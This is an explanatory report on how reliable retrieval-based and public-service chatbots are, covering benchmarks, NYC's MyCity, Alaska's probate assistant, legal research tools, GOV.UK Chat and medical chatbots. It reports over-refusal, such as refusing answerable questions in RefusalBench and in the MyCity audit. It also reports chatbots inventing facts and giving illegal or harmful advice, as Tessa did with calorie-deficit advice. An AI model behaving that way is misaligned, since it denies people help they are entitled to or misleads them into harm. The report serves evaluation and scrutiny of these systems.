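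One remedy is to have a separate model judge whether the passages are sufficient. The best judge that Joren and colleagues tried matched the human labels 93% of the time. Models still answered many questions correctly when the passages were judged insufficient, so the researchers thought a rule of always abstaining in such cases was too blunt. They instead combined the judgement with the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by between 2% and 10%. A deployer that wants only supported answers has less reason to avoid the simpler rule, because many of the correct answers it would lose are true but unsupported, like the tip about a hardship fund. The benefits office already counts such answers as failures.

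Passages can also have other defects, such as contradicting each other. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer and altered the question or its passages in 176 ways, including introducing contradictions, removing a needed fact and adding a false assumption. The model had to recognise when it should refuse and give the right reason. With a single document, the best of the leading models, Claude 4 Sonnet, did this 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best score was 47.4%, by DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the single-document questions it could have answered. Larger models and models with more time to reason were no better at this task.

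*AbstentionBench* (2025) found similar problems across 20 datasets. Models were nearly perfect at abstaining on a set of well-known unanswerable questions, but almost never abstained when they should have on a set of medical ones. The models tested in this paper and in *RefusalBench* are now old. Newer ones may well have improved, but a deployer shouldn't assume they will do better with its own documents.

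### Two hundred radiology questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supplying documents to models and measured how harmful the remaining errors were. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. They call the method SaFE-Scale and the question set RadSaFE-200. The questions describe findings in words, with no images.

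Before the models answered, a radiologist labelled every option by the harm it could do if someone acted on it. One question describes a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel, and the correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong options are labelled high-risk because they would lead to different surgical treatment. The third wrong option is not, because it names an overlapping condition that wouldn't by itself change the treatment. The radiologist labelled about a third of the 865 options high-risk.

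In the first condition, the models answered without any supplied text. In the second, they received the radiologist's short explanation of why the correct answer was right. In the third, they received the same explanation with one distracting sentence added. The other three conditions used retrieved text. Ordinary retrieval supplied passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. For agentic retrieval, a separate system broke up the question, searched Radiopaedia for material on each option and wrote a report, which all 34 models then received. The last condition filled each model's input with as much retrieved text as would fit.

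| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The figures are averages over the 34 models. The last column counts dangerously overconfident errors, which are harmful answers given with a confidence of at least 0.8. Wind and colleagues asked most models each question 20 times and calculated confidence as 1 − *H*/ln(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of options, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, and *p* is the share of attempts that gave each answer. The extra 1 is for attempts with no valid answer. Confidence is 1 if every attempt agrees and falls as the answers spread out.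 On a four-option question, reaching 0.8 takes at least 19 matching answers out of 20.

With the radiologist's explanation, all 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors. Ordinary retrieval achieved about an eighth of the average accuracy gain and a quarter of the average reduction in high-risk errors. Agentic retrieval achieved over a fifth of the accuracy gain but less of the reduction in high-risk errors than ordinary retrieval. The two kinds of retrieval differed by only about 1.4 high-risk errors per 200 questions, a gap that could easily reverse with other questions. They differed more in dangerous overconfidence. Compared with answering from memory, agentic retrieval made overconfidence worse for 18 models and better for 14. It may have worsened because a tidy report favouring the wrong option leads a model to choose that option every time.

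Real retrieval is unlikely to reach 94.1%, because the radiologist who wrote the explanations knew the answers. For example, the correct option in one question about stents in leg arteries is that patients normally take two anti-clotting drugs afterwards, and the explanation states that guidelines recommend this treatment. A search engine has to find passages without being given the correct option, and few reference articles address a question so directly. Even with such revealing explanations, the models got 5.9% of the questions wrong on average, though that average includes some very small models.

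For the stent question, the distracting sentence was that the drugs may be needed for different lengths of time with different stents, which is relevant to the subject but doesn't affect the answer. Adding one such sentence to each explanation lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it raised high-risk errors by about a third and dangerous overconfidence by almost half. Ordinary search results contain many sentences like this. Filling the input with more text raised accuracy by only half a point over memory alone and made the models take 50% longer.

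In this study, discarding answers that the model gave inconsistently would have let most dangerous errors through. When models answered from memory, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. Taking the most common of several answers from the same model changed the average results by no more than a point. Three models voting together were on average slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone. With ordinary retrieval, all three chose the same wrong option on 6.5% of questions.

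High-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models answered from memory, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of 15 questions out of 200. These 15 questions account for about 46% of all the high-risk errors, based on a sum of the published counts. Every model got the worst question wrong, and 33 of the 34 chose a high-risk option. An average score wouldn't identify such questions, but a hospital that found its own could improve the documents behind them or send the questions to staff, which might remove much of the danger with little work.

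Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't abstain, ask for more information or explain a doubt. The researchers tested only models they could download and run themselves, which excludes closed models such as Claude and Gemini. The harm labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist, working separately, agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels and applied that label to 69% of options, compared with the first radiologist's 33%, so the percentages of high-risk errors would change a lot with a different labeller. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable, since all six use the same labels.

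Wind and colleagues conclude that the evidence a clinic supplies matters more than its choice of model. The evidence condition, meaning what the model was given to work from, explains 43% of the variation in accuracy, and the model family explains 9%. However, two of the six conditions almost give the model the answer, so the 43% overstates how much the evidence would matter to an organisation choosing between realistic options. When models answered from memory, average accuracy differed by about 18 points between model families, while average accuracy in the three retrieval conditions differed by no more than about 4 points. The study supports improving the documents, but it is weaker evidence that the choice of model matters little.

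### How faithful are current models to their documents?

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that measures how closely models stick to the documents they are given. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer version that covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for selected models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B.

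More recent scores tend to be high. The averages above 0.96 in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* come from GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 also did the marking. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found scores between 0.893 and 0.902 with every search method it tested. The paper credits its prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence. That is plausible, but comparing search methods doesn't test the prompt's effect.

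The biomedical study also shows how a faithfulness score can mislead. When the researchers supplied no passages, the score rose to 0.978, because the scoring software looked for claims that contradicted the passages and there were none to contradict. Refusing to answer can also inflate the score. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) added a "don't make it up" instruction, and most models became almost perfectly faithful. But ChatGPT-5-mini scored high while failing to find facts that were in the documents, because it was refusing to answer. A deployer that adds such an instruction should also check how often the chatbot answers.

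Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, avoided some of these problems by generating documents from a database, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details that a document left out. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open-weight models, GLM 4.5, invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and the median model did so for about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested did so for at least 10%. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about a single document correctly but made up answers to 53% of the questions the documents couldn't answer. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably help, and in 53% of the set-ups a higher temperature led to fewer invented answers.

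These rates apply only to questions without an answer in the documents, and the 35 models include many small and older ones. If, as before, the right passage is missing for 15% of the benefits office's questions, a chatbot built on the median model would invent answers to almost 4% of all questions, and one built on GLM 4.5 to about 0.2%. The true figures could be higher, because models may invent answers more often when given a near-miss passage than when the passage is absent. The office could get its own estimate by asking the chatbot about grants that don't exist.

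## What have legal and public-service chatbots got wrong, and how was it found?

Most of the tests so far used questions written by researchers. People ask public chatbots things nobody planned for, and may act on the answers. Some of the most useful evidence on these chatbots comes from reporters and auditors who typed in ordinary questions and checked the replies.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

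The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised that the city's first AI chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, would give business owners easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had already earned people's trust. He also mentioned that Air Canada had been sued after its chatbot gave wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers, and said this couldn't happen to government.

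On 29 March, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY published the chatbot's answers to their own questions. Asked whether a business could take a cut of its workers' tips, the chatbot said yes, although the law forbids it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that it also said businesses could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A city law has banned cashless shops since 2020, and refusing vouchers is illegal except in rare circumstances. Quartz got a similar answer about tips and reported that the chatbot had cited the city's own payroll and tip information to The Markup. That citation would have given an employer who saw it more reason to believe the answer.

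The reporters needed no special access, and after their story was published, readers began testing the chatbot too. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot firmly said no. The Markup then asked the same question twice in the same words and got two replies that were both very different from his. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time, so the differences don't clearly show that its answers vary at random.

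The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas" (Brooklyn Eagle, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024), while a city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that it had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. Staff added a more prominent warning to the web page, telling users not to treat the chatbot's replies as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, probably because the warning was only on the web page and not in the model's input.

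Over time the city corrected some answers. It also seemed to restrict the kinds of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). But in March 2025 the city added content from 311, its general information line, so that the chatbot could answer questions about rubbish collection or childcare as well as business rules.

### What the auditors found

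The city's comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, examined the whole MyCity programme, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's audit of MyCity (2025), published on 30 December, has only a few pages on the chatbot, but they include some simple and revealing tests.

The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information on that and that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they asked the same question again, word for word, it gave a detailed answer. They also got nothing useful when they asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but got a detailed reply when they wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the answers.

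A model typically splits "NYC" and "nyc" into different tokens, so an embedding model can give the two questions slightly different vectors, which may change the passages that the search returns. The difference might also affect a step that sorts questions by topic. This seems the more likely cause, because the refusals used a stock sentence about city government topics, but the auditors didn't trace it. They pointed out that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language may be affected most, since they are more likely to phrase a question unusually.

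A weekly report by the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran MyCity, analysed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including questions about who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. Its overall failure rate can't be worked out from these figures, because the auditors don't explain how staff chose the 48 questions. Staff may have picked them because something had gone wrong.

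Most of the examples in the audit are refusals, whereas the main problem that reporters found in 2024 was confident, false advice. The auditors also repeated questions that the press had shown the chatbot getting wrong, but they published no separate results for those, so it isn't clear whether it still gave illegal advice. The city may have made the chatbot safer by making it refuse more often. That would be reasonable for questions about tips, where a false answer could cost workers money, but there is no similar benefit in refusing to say who the mayor is.

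### The dispute over the accuracy figure

The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot's answers were over 95% accurate week after week. The auditors replied that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts it had recorded, rather than by the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by the number of questions, they calculated rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They added that the office's rate didn't include responses its staff had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

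Suppose people ask 1,000 questions in a week, the office records 900 of them, and its staff judge 864 of the answers accurate. The office would report 96% and the auditors 86.4%, because the auditors would count the 100 unrecorded questions as failures. The true rate could be anywhere from 86.4%, if the chatbot failed on all 100, to 96.4%, if it answered all of them well.

The audit doesn't explain why some questions went unrecorded. If the chatbot didn't reply to them, the auditors are right to count them as failures. If they were spam, or the recording software had a fault, the office has a better case for leaving them out. If the office's rate was between 95% and 99% when the auditors' was 84.8%, roughly 11% to 14% of the questions were missing from the record. An organisation that leaves out that many questions should explain what they were.

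The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, about 97% of which received no rating. Seventy users pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of the ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% of the users who gave feedback, while the office, apparently counting the same 50 ratings, said that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses. The auditors rightly objected that the office was treating everyone who didn't press a button as satisfied. But the 71% figure can't be extended to all users, because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

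Third, the office claimed that the chatbot produced almost no hallucinations. It defined a hallucination as a false or fabricated response, including one that used content from outside the city's business and 311 pages. Unanswered questions don't count under this definition, so the 23 in the weekly report wouldn't have raised the hallucination rate.

The office's records for August 2025 listed no inconsistent responses. Staff could easily have missed them if they reviewed each conversation separately, because they would notice an inconsistency only if two people happened to ask the same question. The auditors found one by asking a question twice, which takes about a minute.

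In its written reply, the office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. It said it already did this and reviewed responses every week. It put the accuracy rate at 95% to 99%, and accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples "without proportional context". This objection has some merit, because a handful of examples can't establish an error rate, and the auditors themselves wrote that their test results couldn't be projected to all of the chatbot's answers. But the examples show that the chatbot was inconsistent. As evidence of its testing, the office supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 exercise, which didn't make clear whether anyone had checked for inconsistency. The office had the conversation records, and could have answered much of the criticism by having independent experts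 mark the chatbot's answers to a random sample of all the questions asked.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the reporters' articles and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first article.

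### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System did much more checking before it opened its chatbot to the public. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a cheap equivalent of the state's family law helpline, where court staff guide callers through the procedure for their situation. The National Center for State Courts gave a grant, and Tom Martin, a lawyer who runs the legal AI company LawDroid, built the chatbot. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team planned to finish in three months but was still working on it more than fifteen months later.

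One reason was that AVA kept going beyond its documents. When the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center, said the chatbot wasn't supposed to use anything outside its knowledge base, and that every model the team tried had trouble with hallucinations. According to Thomson Reuters, the candidate models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. The mistake is easy to understand from how models produce text, because every other US state has a law school and a sentence sending people to one would be reasonable almost anywhere else.

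User testing also revealed a problem that an accuracy score would not have shown. Early versions of AVA offered condolences, but test users said they were tired of hearing condolences from everyone in their lives, so the team removed most of them.

To measure accuracy, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form someone needs to transfer the title of a dead relative's car. Staff put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged whether it was accurate and clear. LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, describes several rounds of this. The team eventually decided the full test took too long and cut it to 16 questions (15 according to the podcast).

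Asking AVA all 91 questions would have cost only around 50 cents, based on the figure Martin gave NBC News of about 11 cents for 20 queries under one set-up. But people had to read the answers, and a wrong answer about probate can be hard to spot. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, 91 take about 15 hours and 16 take less than three. The team would have to repeat that work whenever it changed the instructions or the model.

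The shorter list included questions AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that users were likely to ask. It is a sensible regression test, a fixed set of questions rerun after every change to check whether any answers have got worse. It is a much weaker estimate of AVA's accuracy, because it deliberately includes past failures and LawDroid had already adjusted the chatbot in response to questions from the same set. Sixteen questions are also far too few to show near-perfect accuracy, and Marz had said AVA needed to be 100% accurate because a bad answer could seriously harm a family or an estate.

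The court system responded partly by limiting the chatbot's role. Marz said before the launch that the team was no longer confident a chatbot could do what the human facilitators do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. AVA opened to the public in January 2026. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes a tool that explains procedures, identifies forms and links to the court's pages. It won't tell people what to do in their own case, review a document, or answer questions about other kinds of cases. On the same page, the court assures users that AVA provides information only from the court's web pages. The team designed AVA to work that way, but the law school example from testing showed that it didn't always do so. The court also warns users that AVA may make mistakes and asks them to check the links.

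It's hard to judge how well AVA has worked since then, because the court doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figures yet. The court keeps transcripts of the conversations and has said it might have outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report.

Another legal chatbot, Beagle Plus in British Columbia, has better reported results. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar that also covered AVA, gives its accuracy as 70% with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4. Accuracy rose to 99% after the developers improved the retrieval, filtered responses and brought in legal oversight. In one early error, the chatbot reinforced the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. An accuracy of 99% would be impressive, but its significance depends on how many questions the developers asked, who marked the answers, and whether the filter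 raised the score by withholding answers to difficult questions.

### Legal research tools that promised not to hallucinate

Legal research companies have far more documents than a court's self-help site, and some made much bolder promises. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations in its AI research tool "to nearly zero". Other providers advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) observed that no company had published evidence for such claims and that marketing materials often didn't define the term.

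The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and put them to three products and to GPT-4. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before they had the results so that they couldn't pick a more striking analysis afterwards. They checked the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, gave accurate information that didn't address the question, or cited no source for its claims.

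The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The table includes the published figures and others calculated from them by subtraction. Its last column shows the share of answers that were hallucinations, excluding incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinations among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
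| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

When Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, that answer contained a hallucination about as often as one from Westlaw's tool. Its usual hallucination rate, which counts all responses, is much lower than Westlaw's and about the same as that of Lexis+ AI, largely because it often didn't give a complete answer. As with MyCity, the choice of denominator changes which product looks dependable.

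All three products still did better than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. The remaining errors would be difficult for a busy lawyer to catch. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. When a question wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg hadn't joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI didn't correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

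In both the *Casey* answer and the £250 heating grant example, a chatbot repeats something that used to be true. A benefits office can fix that by deleting last year's leaflet, but a legal database has to keep overruled cases because lawyers still need to read them. The software therefore has to identify which law is in force, and searching for similar wording doesn't help much. Magesh and colleagues describe related difficulties. A passage may match the question closely but come from the wrong state or apply only under special conditions. Even when the search finds a special rule, the model may instead apply the general rule, which appeared more often in its training data. Some legal questions also have no settled answer, so no set of documents could resolve them.

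The study is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to these products, because the companies have had a long time to change them and the comparison model was GPT-4. The researchers also designed the questions to reveal weaknesses, so 17% to 33% was not the error rate for everyday legal work. The study was still strong evidence against the promise that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations.

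### When AI tools outscored lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), a later study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, was much more favourable. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm, using 200 questions that US law firms had written to represent their everyday research. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't rely on generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and a third checked any score of zero.

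Accuracy counted for half of the total score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Every product beat the lawyers on all three criteria. ChatGPT and the specialist products both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the specialist products averaged six points higher for the quality of their sources, which was their main advantage in this study.

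The lawyers did better than you would think from their average score. They received fewer zeros than the AI products and often got partial credit, which Vals AI attributes to their short, direct answers. A short answer can be entirely correct and still lose marks for leaving out part of the reference answer. For a client, an answer that omits a secondary point might be less dangerous than one that is completely wrong. The lawyers also outperformed the AI products on four of the ten question types. The lawyers and three of the four AI products did significantly worse on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, while ChatGPT's average didn't change.

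The products also had some help, because each question specified which jurisdiction to search. This removed one of the difficulties that Magesh and colleagues described. One question accidentally specified the wrong jurisdiction, and Vals AI excluded it from the scores. Three of the four products identified the mistake and answered under the right law, which is encouraging after the Ginsburg example. On the other hand, the study allowed no follow-up questions, whereas real users can ask for clarification.

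The bigger reservation is that all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Thomson Reuters and vLex did have products in an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. It might have had several reasons, but if vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make AI legal research look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

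For the same reason, the study can't be used to update Magesh and colleagues' figures for Lexis+ AI or Westlaw. The scores aren't comparable either. Vals AI gave partial credit, so an average accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right, and it didn't report a hallucination rate. A firm could reasonably conclude that good AI tools were competitive with lawyers on single research questions by July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers, and that they have probably improved since. But it would still have to test the product it means to buy. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide of court submissions containing invented citations or incorrect legal analysis from AI.

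### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat has some of the best published results among public-service chatbots. The Government Digital Service began with a prototype in July 2023 and spent nearly three years testing before the general launch. In the first of two public pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and the team scored 1,084 of the answers by hand. In the second, 641 users of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that were within the chatbot's scope. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to the 90% reported in March 2026. The team credits the rise to both its data scientists and improvements in the underlying models.

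MyCity's claimed accuracy was higher, at over 95%, but that figure came from recorded prompts only, while the Government Digital Service marks strictly and reports its answer rate separately. A chatbot that scores 90% under strict marking could easily be more reliable than one that scores 95% under lenient marking.

The pilots also led to design changes. GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer when a user's phrasing kept it from answering with confidence, so the team enabled it to ask a clarifying question. With MyCity, the parent looking for a summer camp had to guess that a different word order would work. The Government Digital Service explains that when GOV.UK has only part of the information a user needs, the chatbot can now give a partial answer and point to the closest guidance. The team also had to find improvements that work across all subjects, because fixing individual questions isn't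 practical with hundreds of thousands of pages.

Users tried 508 times during the pilots to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The team reports that its safeguards stopped all of these attempts, but this depends on the team having recognised every one. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, though this evidence is thinner because the team lists only 45 survey responses for the app study. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were happier in tests that simulated faster answers.

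Careful testing probably explains only part of the difference between London and New York, because GOV.UK Chat reached the public more than two years after MyCity, when much better models were available. But the pilots let the GOV.UK Chat team find unanswered questions and change the design before most people could use it. New York also called its chatbot a pilot, and later a beta product, while offering it to the public on an official website.

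GOV.UK Chat became available to everyone with the app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that week (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), although they have to opt in to use the chatbot. Almost immediately, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tested the chatbot with a series of common tax questions and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

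The chatbot answered some questions well. When LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, it correctly said that the threshold for savings income is £10,000 and added that other circumstances might still require a return. But it also said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so an owner who bought the house for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 could owe tax on a £100,000 gain despite receiving no money. The chatbot may have applied the rule for spouses, whose gifts to each other usually don't trigger the tax, but LITRG doesn't identify the cause.

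A third answer was harder to classify. LITRG wrote as someone with a £33,000 pension and asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot said no. People have to repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so the answer is right for someone who has only the pension but wrong for someone who also earns £3,000 from a part-time job. Later in the reply, the chatbot suggested checking total income and linked to the correct guidance. An assessor who reads the whole reply might accept it, even though a pensioner who stops after the first sentence could get an unexpected bill.

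LITRG thought the chatbot was less accurate on tax than the official 90%, but it stressed that its sample was much smaller and didn't publish a score. Both assessments could be right, since if a quarter of all questions were about tax, the chatbot could get 75% of those and 95% of the others right and still reach 90% overall. Tax could well be harder than average, because the answer often depends on facts that the user hasn't mentioned. The chatbot also can't draw on the tax authority's detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The Government Digital Service could show whether tax is a weak spot by publishing its accuracy figures for each subject.

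## How reliable are medical chatbots once patients and clinicians use them?

GOV.UK Chat's answer about winter fuel payments would be wrong for a pensioner who forgot to mention a part-time job. Missing information is more dangerous with medical chatbots, because patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Models do very well on medical exams, but exam questions come with the relevant facts already picked out.

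### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, planned to close its 20-year-old telephone helpline but keep offering a chatbot called Tessa, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). Researchers had worked with a company called Cass to design Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The first version dated from 2018, and Gizmodo reported that NEDA insisted it was a simple call-and-response program, not AI. Such a program picks from replies that people wrote in advance, so experts can read every possible reply before anyone uses it.

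Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa after hearing about the helpline. It advised her to count calories and aim for a daily deficit of up to 1,000, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* adds that it suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, although it also warned against rapid weight loss. NEDA later took Tessa offline. Much of this resembles ordinary diet advice, so a doctor who marked the replies without knowing who had asked might have passed them, even though such advice could make an eating disorder worse.

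According to NPR's account, carried by Michigan Public (2023), the problem came from AI features that were not part of the original design. Cass probably added them, since it supplied the software. NEDA insisted that Tessa wasn't AI, so the charity may not have known what had changed. Its chief executive pointed to a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women, but if that trial tested the prewritten replies, it provided no evidence about replies that a later version generated. Asking a few questions about weight loss after the upgrade would probably have exposed the problem.

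Chatbots that generate their replies may still be suitable for this group. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues that included adults at raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among chatbot users than among people on a waiting list. This comparison makes it easier to show a benefit, because people on a waiting list get no attention. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that comparing an engaging chatbot with a minimal alternative can bias the estimated benefit.

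### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. The 1,298 participants were from the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder. Doctors devised the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening haemorrhage, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a next step, from looking after themselves at home to going to hospital.

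The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in a comparison group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People who used the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The comparison group identified the condition over 40% of the time and chose the right action about as often as those who used the models.

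Accuracy in identifying the condition fell by 60 points, while accuracy in choosing the action fell by only 12, partly because the models were not very good at choosing the action to begin with. The action probably matters more for safety, because people with the wrong illness in mind can still get the right diagnosis if they go to hospital, but not if they stay at home.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that users often didn't know what information the model needed and struggled to tell good suggestions from bad when replies mixed the two. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Some participants ignored a correct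 diagnosis.

Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache" and got a reply suggesting a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so there was some reason for the different advice. But a doctor who heard only "terrible headache" and a stiff neck would ask how quickly the headache began.

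StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) notes that the researchers chose these three models because the models recognised nearly every case when given all the facts. The models date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, but more medical knowledge could have added little to a score of 95%. Any large improvement would have to come from the conversation, for example from a model asking how a headache began before suggesting a migraine.

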